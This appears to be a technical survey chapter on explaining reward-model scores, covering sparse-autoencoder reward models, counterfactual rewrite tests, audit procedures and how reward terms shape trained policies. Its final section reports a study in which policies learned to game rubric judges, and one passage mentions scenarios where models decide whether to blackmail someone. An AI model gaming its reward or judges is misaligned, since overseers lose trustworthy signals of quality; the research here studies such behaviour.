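### SARM: a reward model built on features

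Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, removed the error term by building a reward model, SARM, that scores a response from the features themselves. They did this in two stages:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activity from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model while it read about a billion tokens of web text. They used only the last token of each sentence, which is usually a punctuation mark, because they wanted features of whole passages and not of single words. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the autoencoder had 65,536 features and kept the 192 strongest.
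2. They discarded the decoder and all the language model's later layers, and gave each feature a weight. They then trained these weights and the remaining layers on about 80,000 preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry rule, leaving the encoder fixed.

The score is then exactly

r = Σ z_i w_i.

This split explains SARM and not the reward models that developers already use. It also needs no ratings of separate attributes, which ArmoRM does.

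To name the features, Zhang and colleagues collected the passages that activated each one and asked GPT-4o to describe what the passages had in common. One feature that GPT-4o linked to calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080, and one it linked to ethical considerations has a weight of +0.00071. The features it linked to derogatory or offensive language and to harmful advice have weights of −0.00083 and −0.00088, respectively.

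The largest SARM model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 as a judge, 71.8 for an ordinary reward model from the team that released SARM's preference data, and 66.5 for ArmoRM. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one of the same size lowered SARM's score to 68.4. This drop shows that the learned features help to predict preferences. Zhang and colleagues also take it as confirmation that the model uses interpretable features, but the features could improve the score whether or not GPT-4o named them correctly.

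The researchers also tested whether they could steer the scores. They found the feature most associated with preferred responses to safety prompts in one dataset, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored the responses in RewardBench 2. Scores for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while the distribution of all other scores hardly changed.

Part of this result is guaranteed, because multiplying a weight by m adds (m − 1)w_i z_i to the score of every response in which the feature is active and nothing to the rest. The test also gives evidence that the feature is active in safe answers to safety prompts more than elsewhere. However, the comparison group combined rejected answers to safety prompts with answers on every other subject, so a rise among the rejected answers could have been hard to see. The test also covered only one feature, which the researchers had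 picked for its association with safety.

*SparseRM* (2025) takes a similar approach but first selects the features related to preference and then trains a single layer to score responses from them.

### SAFER: finding safety features in a reward model

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, searched an ordinary reward model for features related to safety. They trained the model on about 102,000 preference pairs and fitted an autoencoder with 16,384 features to its activations three quarters of the way through its layers. The remaining layers process those activations further before producing the score, so the score cannot be split exactly among the features.

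For each feature, they added up its activity over all the preferred responses (h⁺) and all the rejected ones (h⁻) and calculated

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features and prevents rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the features with the largest positive or negative s were to safety. The researchers kept the 32 that received the top rating of 5. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o and human annotators gave the same rating more than 80% of the time.

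Shi and colleagues intervened on the training data, not the features. They used the 32 features to rank the preference pairs by how strongly each favoured safe behaviour. They then reversed the labels of the top-ranked pairs, or removed the bottom-ranked ones, and trained new reward models. The table shows the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter model on two parts of RewardBench.

| Change to the training data | Safety | Chat |
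|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| 5% of labels reversed, chosen at random | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| 5% reversed, chosen by reward gap | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| 5% reversed, chosen by safety features | 75.1% | 90.5% |
| 4% of pairs removed, chosen at random | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| 4% removed, chosen by reward gap | 94.5% | 91.9% |
| 4% removed, chosen by safety features | 96.5% | 90.9% |

Reversing the labels of pairs chosen by the safety features harmed safety the most and did not harm chat. Removing pairs gave a much smaller benefit, about 0.6 to 1.6 points depending on how many the researchers removed. The features are evidently good at finding the training examples that teach safety. But this doesn't show that the original reward model used those features to score responses, since a program that only recognised safe and unsafe text might have picked many of the same pairs.

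### Do the names fit the features?

Even when a reward model's score splits exactly into features, those features can be mislabeled, just as a judge's sub-scores can. SARM computes the score directly from its features, so removing an active feature changes the score by exactly that feature's contribution. However, this does not show which property of the response activated the feature.

Some of GPT-4o's names for SARM's features fit the published examples only loosely. The examples for "ethical considerations" include a warning about sharing sensitive information, but also a polite offer to answer further questions. One example for "derogatory and offensive" is a mild joke about tourists in a bar. Two of the three examples for "calculations and programming" end with a boxed final answer, so that feature may respond partly to formatting.

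SAFER's highest-ranked feature raises a similar doubt. GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Its s of +0.59 means it was more active in the preferred, safer responses, whereas someone who trusted the description would expect it to count against a response. The feature may respond to harmful subjects in general, including when a response condemns them.

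A common way to check a feature's name is to have a language model describe the feature from some examples and then predict which new passages will activate it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) measures interpretability by the share of correct predictions. If boxed answers appear mainly in mathematics, the names "mathematics" and "boxed answers" could both do well on this test. Another problem, raised in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), is that rewording a response without changing its meaning can expose unstable features.

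Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show how easily a feature's name can overstate what the feature captures. They collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward attempts at reasoning problems and trained an autoencoder on a language model's activity as it read them. A selected group of features separated the two sets cleanly, but those features may have captured completeness or length rather than good reasoning. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward attempts, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. The high-reward attempts were also much longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453.

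A simple classifier that saw only length, the presence of a boxed answer and whether the reasoning section had been closed ranked a random high-reward answer above a random low-reward one about 70% of the time. A classifier that used words and phrases did so 75% of the time on new examples. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly reflected whether the answer was complete. They had also chosen the features because they separated high-reward from low-reward answers, so the clean separation was partly a result of that choice. The study was small and used a language model instead of a reward model, but its controls would be just as useful for reward model features.

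### Looking for a suspected reason

A developer who already suspects that a reason has no term can search for that reason in the reward model's activity. Nadaf compared activity on contrasting responses to find directions for six qualities, including verbosity, and added each direction to the activity of two reward models. In Skywork-Reward, adding one unit of the verbosity direction raised the score by 0.91. In ArmoRM, whose designers had corrected for verbosity, the same addition lowered the score very slightly.

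Here too, the directions' names may not describe what they represent. In Skywork-Reward, the direction for confidence raised the score by 0.77 and the direction for hedging raised it by 0.71, although hedging is nearly the opposite of confidence. The six directions may share a component, such as general quality, that has little to do with their names. When Nadaf compared longer and shorter versions of responses, Skywork-Reward scored the shorter ones higher, but this test had only three pairs.

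Nadaf also found that a part of the model can contribute a lot to the score without being necessary for it. Each reward model has 64 internal parts, and the score is exactly the sum of their contributions, plus the contribution of the initial input and a constant. To test a part's importance, Nadaf replaced its activity on the preferred response with its activity on the rejected one. In one comparison, a part in the last layer contributed 5.60 points, but replacing its activity had almost no effect. Replacing a part in the first layer changed the score by 30.31 points, because every later layer builds on its output. Over three comparisons per model, the average rank correlation between contribution and importance was −0.26 for Skywork-Reward and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Nadaf did not repeat the test with sparse autoencoder features.

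These methods have not yet been shown to reliably find reasons nobody expected. Zhang and colleagues illustrate SARM with four qualities that a rubric writer could easily have thought of: calculations, ethics, offensive language and harmful advice. SAFER would discard most unexpected reasons, because its GPT-4o filter removes features that seem unrelated to safety, even if they distinguish preferred from rejected responses. It would remove a feature for length, for example.

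## How can one test whether a term caused the preference?

The most direct test is to change the quality that the term names, leave the rest of the response alone, and score it again. If B beat A because B was shorter, a longer B with the same content should score lower. The edited copy, called a counterfactual rewrite, approximates a response that differs from the original in only one way.

A breakdown also implies how large the change should be. In the first worked example, brevity had a weight of 0.2, and B scored 0.8 for brevity while A scored 0.2. Padding B until its brevity drops to 0.2 should lower its total by 0.12, from 0.72 to 0.60, so that A wins by 0.07. Making B no clearer than A should lower B's total by only 0.03, so B should still win.

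If a program adds up the sub-scores, the test only has to show whether the edit changes the right one. If a judge writes its own verdict, the test also has to show whether the verdict changes with that sub-score.

Even a large edit may not change a sub-score. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept a conversation and a criterion fixed and gave a judge two responses, one written to satisfy the criterion and one to violate it. The verdicts should have differed in every pair, but they differed in only 37.7%. Both the judge and the model that wrote the responses were small, and some responses may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, even though the researchers checked them.

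### When correlations and edits disagree

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) was an early study that used both correlations and edits. Judges compared chatbots' answers on Arena-Hard Auto, overall and on five criteria. Across the chatbots, correctness had a correlation of 0.88 with the overall score, averaged over four judges, while conciseness had only 0.11. The correlation for style was 0.999.

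The researchers then altered all the answers of one chatbot and measured how much of its overall score it lost.

| Version | How the researchers made it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bland | GPT-4o-mini used as few different words as possible | 8% |
| Wrong | The research team changed one important fact in each answer | 13% |
| Concise | GPT-4o-mini compressed each answer as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic | GPT-4o-mini made the tone rude and jeering | 96% |

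The edits suggest that compression affects the reward much more than errors do. The correlations suggest the opposite, but the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.

A correlation between correctness scores and overall scores across chatbots does not show how much one chatbot's overall score would fall if its answers became less correct. A generally better chatbot could score higher on both even if correctness had no effect on the judge's verdicts. Feuer and colleagues found signs of such an overlap in 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o, where correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on one underlying factor.

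The edits also differed greatly in size. In a published example about building a chatbot, the wrong version reversed one piece of advice about formatting data, while the concise version shortened nearly every explanation and dropped the friendly opening and closing. To compress answers, GPT-4o-mini followed instructions to remove helpful tips and code comments and to turn lists into blocks of text. The edit therefore affected completeness, tone and layout as well as length. According to the judge's instructions, short answers typically score higher on conciseness, so most of the 63% loss probably came from other criteria.

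The correlations came from four judges and many chatbots, while the losses came from one judge and one chatbot. The 13% loss is also ambiguous, because the judge may have detected the errors but given them little weight, or it may have missed them. Comparing the correctness scores before and after the edit would help distinguish the two.

### Rewriting along preset attributes

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses rewrites to explain individual comparisons. The method has a fixed list of 15 attributes, including clarity, correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in a response and then rewrites the response around them. It makes the winning response worse on that attribute and the losing response better.

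Let y⁺ be the winner and y⁻ the loser. A rewritten winner ỹ⁺ reverses the preference if

r(x, ỹ⁺) < r(x, y⁻),

and a rewritten loser ỹ⁻ does so if r(x, ỹ⁻) > r(x, y⁺). Jiang and colleagues reserve the word "counterfactual" for rewrites that reverse the preference. They call the others semifactuals, since the winner stays the same even though the response has changed.

On a dataset of potentially harmful requests, the method found preference-reversing rewrites of both the winner and the loser in 69% of comparisons, compared with 22% for random rewrites by GPT-4o. On a dataset with much longer responses, the figures were 33% and 4%.

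To find a reward model's general tendencies, Jiang and colleagues calculated how often rewriting responses to change each attribute reversed the model's preferences. One result supports the method. Only one of their three reward models had trained on the dataset of harmful requests. When GPT-4o worsened the winning responses in that dataset, this model was the most sensitive to harmlessness and a few related attributes, and its ranking of the attributes differed from the other two models' rankings.

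Whether an edit reverses the preference depends on the original margin as well as the edit's effect. Padding B lowers its reward by 0.12, which is enough to overturn a lead of 0.05 but not one of 0.20. An attribute may therefore have a high reversal rate partly because the comparisons were close.

The rewrites can also change too much. GPT-4o was told to alter the given attribute and to make the response better or worse overall than the other response. In a comparison about betting on dog fights, the rewrite meant to improve the losing response's handling of sensitive information added details on how to spot a winning dog. The reward went up, but this is little evidence of how sensitivity affects it.

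Rewriting winners also produced a different ranking of the most important attributes than rewriting losers did, and the rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.03 to 0.49. Jiang and colleagues therefore consider the two directions separately. A claim that clarity has the most effect on the reward model's preferences may be true of only one direction.

A smaller edit is easier to interpret because it leaves fewer other explanations for a preference. Jiang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o often made replies such as "What do you mean?" less appropriate by inserting "the hell". They collected 110 of these pairs, in which the main difference was the rude phrase, and tested five reward models on them. The three small models scored the rude version higher in 51% to 75% of pairs, and the two models with 8 billion parameters did so in 30% and 15%.

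### Rewriting twice

Language models often make corrections that nobody asked for. GPT-4o, for example, corrects nearly all spelling mistakes when it rewrites a text for another purpose. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) proposes rewriting each response twice to cancel such side effects.

They want to measure the average effect of a quality W, which a response either has (W = 1) or lacks (W = 0):

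effect = E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))].

Here y(1) and y(0) are versions of a response identical except for W. The simplest estimate compares the average reward of existing responses with and without the quality. This estimate includes the effect of anything that tends to accompany the quality. For example, if typos lower the reward and positive film reviews contain fewer typos than negative ones, the estimate will overstate the reward for positive sentiment.

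Comparing each response with a single rewrite removes many of these differences but introduces the rewriter's side effects. To see how, let Z be the features that the rewriter always leaves alone, such as topic, and let ξ be those it may change by accident, such as spelling. Suppose that the reward is a sum of two parts:

R = g(W, Z) + h(ξ).

Take a response that has the quality. The first rewrite removes the quality and changes ξ to ξ′, so

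R(original) − R(first rewrite) = [g(1, Z) − g(0, Z)] + [h(ξ) − h(ξ′)].

The first bracket is the effect of the quality. The second is an error, which is negative if the rewriter has improved the spelling. RATE therefore asks the rewriter to put the quality back, which changes the accidental features again, to ξ″. It then compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original:

R(second rewrite) − R(first rewrite) = [g(1, Z) − g(0, Z)] + [h(ξ″) − h(ξ′)].

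If ξ′ and ξ″ come from the same distribution, the last bracket averages to zero. For a response that starts without the quality, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it, so the order of subtraction is reversed. The overall estimate is the average over all responses.

The derivation's two main assumptions are that the rewriter's side effects do not depend on whether it is adding or removing the quality, and that they affect the reward additively, without interacting with the quality or the unchanged features. Reber and colleagues prove that under these assumptions the estimate is correct on average and becomes more precise with more data. They present the proof as showing that imperfect rewrites can give a valid estimate, not that they always will.

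Two of their published examples show the difference a second rewrite can make:

| Response and quality tested | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt film review: starting with a vowel | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Untidy answer about video games: being longer | 0.117 | 0.155 | 0.147 | +0.038 | +0.007 |

After a single rewrite, the first reward model appears to give lower scores to reviews that start with a vowel, but the score changed because the rewrite also corrected typos. In the second example, which uses ArmoRM, most of the apparent benefit of length disappears when both versions are tidy. These are individual cases, and the side effects of rewriting cancel only on average.

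Reber and colleagues tested RATE in cases where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured the effect of the first letter on a reward model called FsfairX. As they added more typos, RATE's estimate stayed near zero, while the other two estimates became increasingly negative. They also measured the effect of length on a program that classifies the sentiment of reviews. As they made long reviews more likely to be positive, the effect estimated by the simple comparison grew, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly, and RATE's stayed near zero.

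For real reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the simple comparison did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards long answers may be largely an artefact of comparing responses that also differ in other ways.

Length is a difficult case for RATE, though. A rewriter that lengthens an answer may add explanations, and one that shortens it may cut them. These side effects depend on the direction of the edit, so a second rewrite does not cancel them. RATE would then measure the effect of length plus that of any information the rewriter added or removed.

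RATE is also a tool for testing general claims, such as "this reward model rewards brevity". It cannot show whether brevity decided one particular comparison unless someone repeats the rewriting many times for that pair. This need not be expensive, since Reber and colleagues spent about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

### Proposing reasons and testing them

A list of preset attributes cannot include every reason for a preference. He and colleagues therefore train a language model to propose its own reasons for a reward model's scores. They use their two-way test, which adds a stated quality to the losing response and removes it from the winning one, as the source of training data:

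1. GPT-4o writes reasons for about 4,800 comparisons, and a smaller language model learns to imitate them.
2. The smaller model proposes several reasons for each of about 4,000 comparisons.
3. Another language model carries out the additions and removals, and the reward model scores the results.
4. The smaller model trains to prefer reasons that passed both tests over reasons that did not.

After training, the model can explain a new comparison without any rewriting. He and colleagues evaluated it on 300 unseen comparisons, with three reasons for each. The table shows the results for the reward model FsfairX and the best of three trained explainers. For the last column, a judge used each reason to guess which response had scored higher.

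| Source of the reasons | Passed the add test | Passed the remove test | Passed both | Predicted the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preset attributes | 27% | 28% | 21% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% | 75% |
| Trained explainer | 65% | 59% | 48% | 92% |

The preset attributes predicted the preference as well as GPT-4o's reasons did, but they passed both tests much less often. A reason's ability to predict the winner of a past comparison is therefore weak evidence that it is faithful.

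The preset attributes did worse on each test than the 50% expected if edits raised or lowered scores at random. This may be partly because an edit that leaves the score unchanged counts as a failure. A bare name such as "verbosity" also does not indicate whether the reward model favours more or less of it. A judge gave the preset attributes an average of only 0.49 out of 2 for correctly describing the direction of the difference.

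The comparison does not show how well Jiang and colleagues' full method would have done, because GPT-4o only chose three attributes from their list for each pair. The full method tests every attribute by rewriting and can discard those with little effect.

The trained explainer learned from the kind of test that He and colleagues then used to evaluate it, so its lead may partly come from learning to suggest qualities that are easy to edit. More than half of its reasons still failed at least one test.

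Correcting the reward models provides better evidence that the reasons are useful. He et al. looked for reasons that passed both tests in cases where a reward model's preference differed from people's, and kept those that seemed unrelated to quality, such as padding or polished language. They added these features to losing responses and trained the reward model to keep ranking them lower. FsfairX's score on a benchmark of such tricks rose from 70.2 to 77.8, compared with 74.8 after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. For another reward model, the gain over ordinary data was only 0.4 points.

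### Side effects of an edit

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes ideal counterfactual versions of a text as intractable and treats rewrites by language models as approximations. Definitions of the ideal also differ. Reber and colleagues want every other aspect of the response to stay fixed, so a shorter answer must keep all its information, while *Causal Rubrics* allows the changed quality to have its normal consequences, so the answer may lose some. Someone testing a brevity term has to choose between these definitions.

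It is easy to overlook that an edit meant to test one feature can change others. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a user asks why cattle can fly, and the losing response confusingly states that cattle have "wings or the ability to fly" but cannot naturally do so. The proposed reason for its low score is that the reward model favors responses that give a direct answer before any context. The add test puts "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rises from 0.30 to 3.03. But the edit also adds a clear, correct statement that the response lacked, so correctness could account for much of the increase.

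This example comes from a check of 50 comparisons in which two judges gave the edits an average of more than 9 out of 10 for changing only what they should. High ratings from a language model evidently don't rule out side effects.

*Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing each targeted edit with paraphrases that change a similar amount of text. If changing a patient's gender shifts a model's answers no more than ordinary rewording does, the shift is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender. This stricter comparison can still detect real effects, such as the clear gender bias the researchers found in a task of identifying people's occupations from their biographies.

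### Terms that interact

Changing one quality at a time can give the wrong answer when qualities interact. Suppose the scorer gives only the earlier bonus of one point for responses that are both correct and clear. Adding correctness to a response that is neither doesn't change its score. Removing correctness from a response that is both lowers its score by 1, and so does removing clarity. The two removal effects add up to 2, although the two responses' scores differ by only 1. A rule that counts a quality as a reason only if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score would reject both correctness and clarity.

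Redundant qualities cause the reverse problem. If the scorer gives a point for either headings or a numbered list, removing one from a response that has both does not change the score. Someone who tested only removals might conclude that neither matters.

To detect an interaction, one can score four versions of a response, with both qualities, either one, or neither:

I = R(both) − R(first only) − R(second only) + R(neither).

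If I is zero, the two effects add for that response. I is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 in the first example and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 in the second. The number of versions doubles with each extra quality, so this test is practical only for the few terms that matter most.

### Unnatural text

A scorer may react to awkward writing rather than the quality being tested. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of neutral questions and then change it back, one question about folding clothes became one about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". The researchers excluded datasets where the quality was often this poorly defined.

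Artificial edits can also make a real influence look small. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied the written reasoning of language models in scenarios where a model decides whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from elsewhere had little effect on the decision, and the model often ignored them. Replacements that the model generated itself had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. A reward model reads a text without continuing it, so this problem may be larger or smaller for reward models.

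One alternative is to sample many responses from the policy and compare those that naturally differ in the quality being tested. These responses read normally but are likely to differ in other ways too. Developers with access to a reward model's internals can also change the strength of a sparse autoencoder feature without editing any text, though the feature may be mislabeled.

### Direction and size

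He and colleagues count any change in the expected direction as a success, which is a low bar. In one of their examples, a user asks why waves are always on land, and the reward model scores two answers at 4.63 and −4.16. The proposed reason is that the better answer invites the user to say which type of wave they mean. Removing this invitation lowers the score by 0.31. Adding a similar invitation to the worse answer raises its score by 2.47, but the edit also replaces an irrelevant question about the moon.

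The reason passes both tests, but without the invitation, the better answer would still lead by 8.47 points instead of 8.78. The invitation therefore explains only a small part of the gap and did not decide the comparison. An edit supports a breakdown only if it changes the score by about as much as the term's stated contribution.

### How to audit one breakdown

Suppose a developer publishes the breakdown for A and B and says that B won because it was briefer. An auditor needs the prompt, both responses, the sub-scores and weights, and access to the same scorer. The audit could then proceed as follows:

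1. **Write down the predictions.** Padding B to A's level of brevity should lower its total from 0.72 to 0.60. Shortening A to B's level should raise its total from 0.67 to 0.79. Either edit should make A the winner by 0.07.
2. **Measure the noise.** Score the original responses several times. If B's total varies by 0.05 from one run to the next, even its original win is doubtful.
3. **Make several versions of each edit.** Use different rewriters if possible. Ask people who have not seen the scores to check that the length changed and that the facts, clarity and tone did not.
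4. **Add controls.** Paraphrase B without changing its length, much as Chen and colleagues used harmless edits, and shorten each padded version again.
5. **Score every version under the same conditions.** Record all the sub-scores as well as the total. If the judge sees both responses at once, use both orders.
6. **Compare the size of the change with the prediction.** Suppose the padded versions average 0.56 and the re-shortened ones 0.68. The estimated effect of brevity is 0.12, as the breakdown implied. Comparing the padded versions with the original would have given 0.16, because rewriting alone cost 0.04.
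7. **Test the main terms together.** Correctness was the largest term in A's favour, so make versions of B that change brevity, correctness, both and neither, and calculate the interaction.

The pattern of sub-scores helps to locate a fault:

| Result of padding B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Brevity falls by 0.6, the other sub-scores stay the same, and the total falls by 0.12 | The breakdown is right about brevity in this comparison |
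| Brevity barely changes | The brevity score does not track length, or the edit was too small |
| Clarity or correctness also changes | The edit had side effects, or the judge's scores influence one another |
| The total changes by much more or less than the weighted sub-scores | The verdict does not follow from the sub-scores, or a reason has no term |
| Paraphrasing changes the total just as much | The test cannot separate brevity from ordinary rewording |

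A successful audit supports the explanation of one comparison. To claim that the scorer generally rewards brevity, the auditor would need to repeat the test on a random sample of prompts, including some where brevity seemed to make no difference. Publishing the edited responses with their scores would let others check whether each edit changed only its target.

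## Do the terms explain the model that wrote the response?

A breakdown can describe the scorer perfectly and still explain little about the policy. It explains the policy's output only to the extent that the score influenced that output, either during training or when the output was chosen.

### When the score makes the choice

An agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value does so by comparing sums of components, so a breakdown of those sums describes the step that produced the action.

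In best-of-N sampling, the breakdown explains why the user saw B instead of A, but not why the policy wrote either. If only 1% of the policy's responses to a prompt are as brief as B, a batch of 16 has about a 15% chance of including at least one. Otherwise, the system can't return one, however much weight the scorer gives to brevity.

A trained language model that writes a single response computes a probability for each possible next word, picks one and continues, without using a scorer. The reward helped set those probabilities during training, but the developer could delete the reward model afterwards without changing the responses. The terms can therefore explain such a response only through their effect on training.

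### What the reward changes under ideal training

Developers usually train a policy π to earn a high reward without moving too far from the starting model π_0. For a prompt x, the standard objective is

J(π) = E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_0),

where E is the average over the responses y that π writes. The second part is a penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y)/π_0(y)] over the same responses. It is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. A larger β makes it more costly to move away from the starting model.

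The policy that maximises this objective is

π*(y) = π_0(y) e^(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Solving the formula for R and substituting the result into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first part is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy does as well.

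Dividing the probability of A by that of B removes Z(x), because both responses answer the same prompt. Taking logarithms then gives

log[π*(A)/π*(B)] = log[π_0(A)/π_0(B)] + (1/β) Σ w_c [r_c(x, A) − r_c(x, B)].

The last sum is the total of the contributions in the breakdown. The left-hand side is the log-odds of A against B, which is positive when the trained model is more likely to write A. In the worked example, suppose that β is 0.1 and that the starting model favours A by 2:

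| Source | Contribution to A − B | Effect on the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | +2.0 |
| Correctness | +0.10 | +1.0 |
| Clarity | −0.03 | −0.3 |
| Brevity | −0.12 | −1.2 |
| Trained model | | +1.5 |

The three terms together shift the log-odds by 0.5 towards B. The starting model was about 7.4 times as likely to write A as B, and the trained model is still about 4.5 times as likely. The trained model usually writes A even though B scores higher, mainly because the starting model already tended to write A. The breakdown does not include that tendency.

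The result depends heavily on β. The trained model reverses the starting model's preference only if β is below 0.025, and with a β of 0.01 it would be about 20 times as likely to write B. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, developers want the policy to improve without moving toward outputs where the reward model is unreliable.

Under ideal training, the breakdown explains how the reward changed the policy's preference between two responses. It can also be used to predict the preference under a different reward. For example, without the brevity term, the trained model's log-odds would be 2.7 instead of 1.5. Testing this would require training a second policy.

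### How real training differs from the ideal

The formula gives the best of all possible policies, but a real network can represent only some of them. Dymetman shows how much this can matter with a small example in which three of five possible outputs are correct and earn a reward of 1. The starting model gives the correct outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. Because their rewards are equal, ideal training would keep these proportions.

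Suppose the network can reach only two policies. One is correct 93% of the time and keeps the proportions. The other is correct 98% of the time but writes the third output in 88% of cases. With a β below about 0.06, the second policy scores higher on the objective, because the gain in correctness outweighs the larger penalty. That policy writes the third output almost 18 times as often as the second output, although the starting model wrote the second slightly more often and both earn the same reward. A breakdown comparing the two outputs would show no difference on any term.

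Developers also don't optimise the exact objective. PPO, a common training algorithm, only approximates the optimum. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) points out that implementations estimate the penalty from samples and cut off extreme values to reduce noise, which leaves a mismatch with the intended objective that more data does not remove. Some developers drop the penalty altogether, which makes β zero, so the log-odds formula no longer applies.

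Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, showed that GRPO, which compares each response with a group, leads to a different optimum even in theory. One reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of two, the better response always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whether the gap is 0.05 or 5. Another reason is that GRPO's penalty behaves like a KL divergence with the two models swapped. Training still makes higher-scoring responses more likely, but dividing the contributions by β no longer gives the size of the shift. Vojnovic and Yun found that using the ordinary penalty and not dividing by the standard deviation would restore the standard formula.

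### How group-relative training uses the terms

A term that is equal for every response in a group gives GRPO no signal, but it may still have shaped the policy earlier in training.

In an experiment in *GDPO*, researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on mathematics problems. A response earned one point for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). After about 100 steps, nearly every training response met the limit, so the length term rarely differed between responses. By the end of training with GRPO, the share of over-long responses on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, had fallen from 91.5% to 10.8%. Yet a breakdown comparing two of the trained model's responses would usually show a contribution of zero for length.

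When terms do differ within a group, GRPO uses only their total. *BalCapRL* (2026), on training for image captions, proves that this discards information about trade-offs, because different combinations of term values can produce the same advantages. Several recent methods therefore normalise each term separately and add up the results. They include *GDPO* and the method of Ichihara and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) does the same for the criteria of a rubric.

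Separate normalisation also changes how much each term counts. The table shows the advantage of response A in a group of only A and B, with *GDPO*'s weights applied after normalisation.

| Term | Contribution to A − B | A's advantage, total normalised | A's advantage, terms normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | +0.10 | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| Clarity | −0.03 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Brevity | −0.12 | −2.4 | −0.2 |
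| Total | −0.05 | −1.0 | 0 |

Normalising the total multiplies every contribution by 20, so the breakdown still gives the right proportions. Normalising the terms separately removes the size of the gap between the responses on each term. Clarity then counts for more than brevity, although the two responses differ six times as much in brevity as in clarity, and the responses tie overall. A breakdown of the ordinary weighted scores would show B winning on brevity, but training would have treated the two responses as equally good.

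Separate normalisation doesn't preserve every trade-off either. In one example from *GDPO*, two of three responses satisfy only the first criterion and the third satisfies only the second. All three totals are 1, so GRPO gives no signal. The separately normalised terms are nonzero but exact opposites, so with equal weights they also cancel.

On the AIME problems, the small model trained with GDPO was right 29.4% of the time, compared with 23.1% for GRPO, and fewer of its responses were too long.

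Changing a weight changes every breakdown but may have little effect on behaviour. When the researchers halved the weight on length for a larger model, the share of over-long AIME responses shifted by only 0.2 percentage points with GRPO and 0.6 with GDPO. They then changed the rule so that only correct responses could earn the point for length. With GDPO, the share of over-long responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, and accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%. The model had apparently been giving up correct answers to keep to the limit, because the limit was easier to satisfy, and a reader could not have learned this from the weights alone.

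### When a policy exploits the terms

A policy can also learn to raise a sub-score without improving the quality that the sub-score is named after. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on medical and science questions, with one judge checking its responses against rubrics. A panel of three stronger models also graded the responses but had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

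| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weaker judge, the whole panel rejected most of the newly credited criteria. In about a third of all such cases, the criterion asked for two things and the response supplied only one. In about a fifth, the response was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks a similar quantity, the share of all criteria that a training judge credits and a stronger judge rejects. A breakdown based on the training judge's verdicts would present these mistakes as reasons a response was good.

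Mahmoud and colleagues also tested whether the policy was learning to follow the rubric. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and compared the probabilities of those responses with and without the rubric in the prompt. If training teaches the policy to follow the rubric unprompted, the two sets of probabilities should move closer together. They converged until the end of training with the stronger judge, but only partway through with the weaker judge, even though the training reward kept rising. The later gains in reward with the weaker judge must therefore have come largely from something other than following the rubric.

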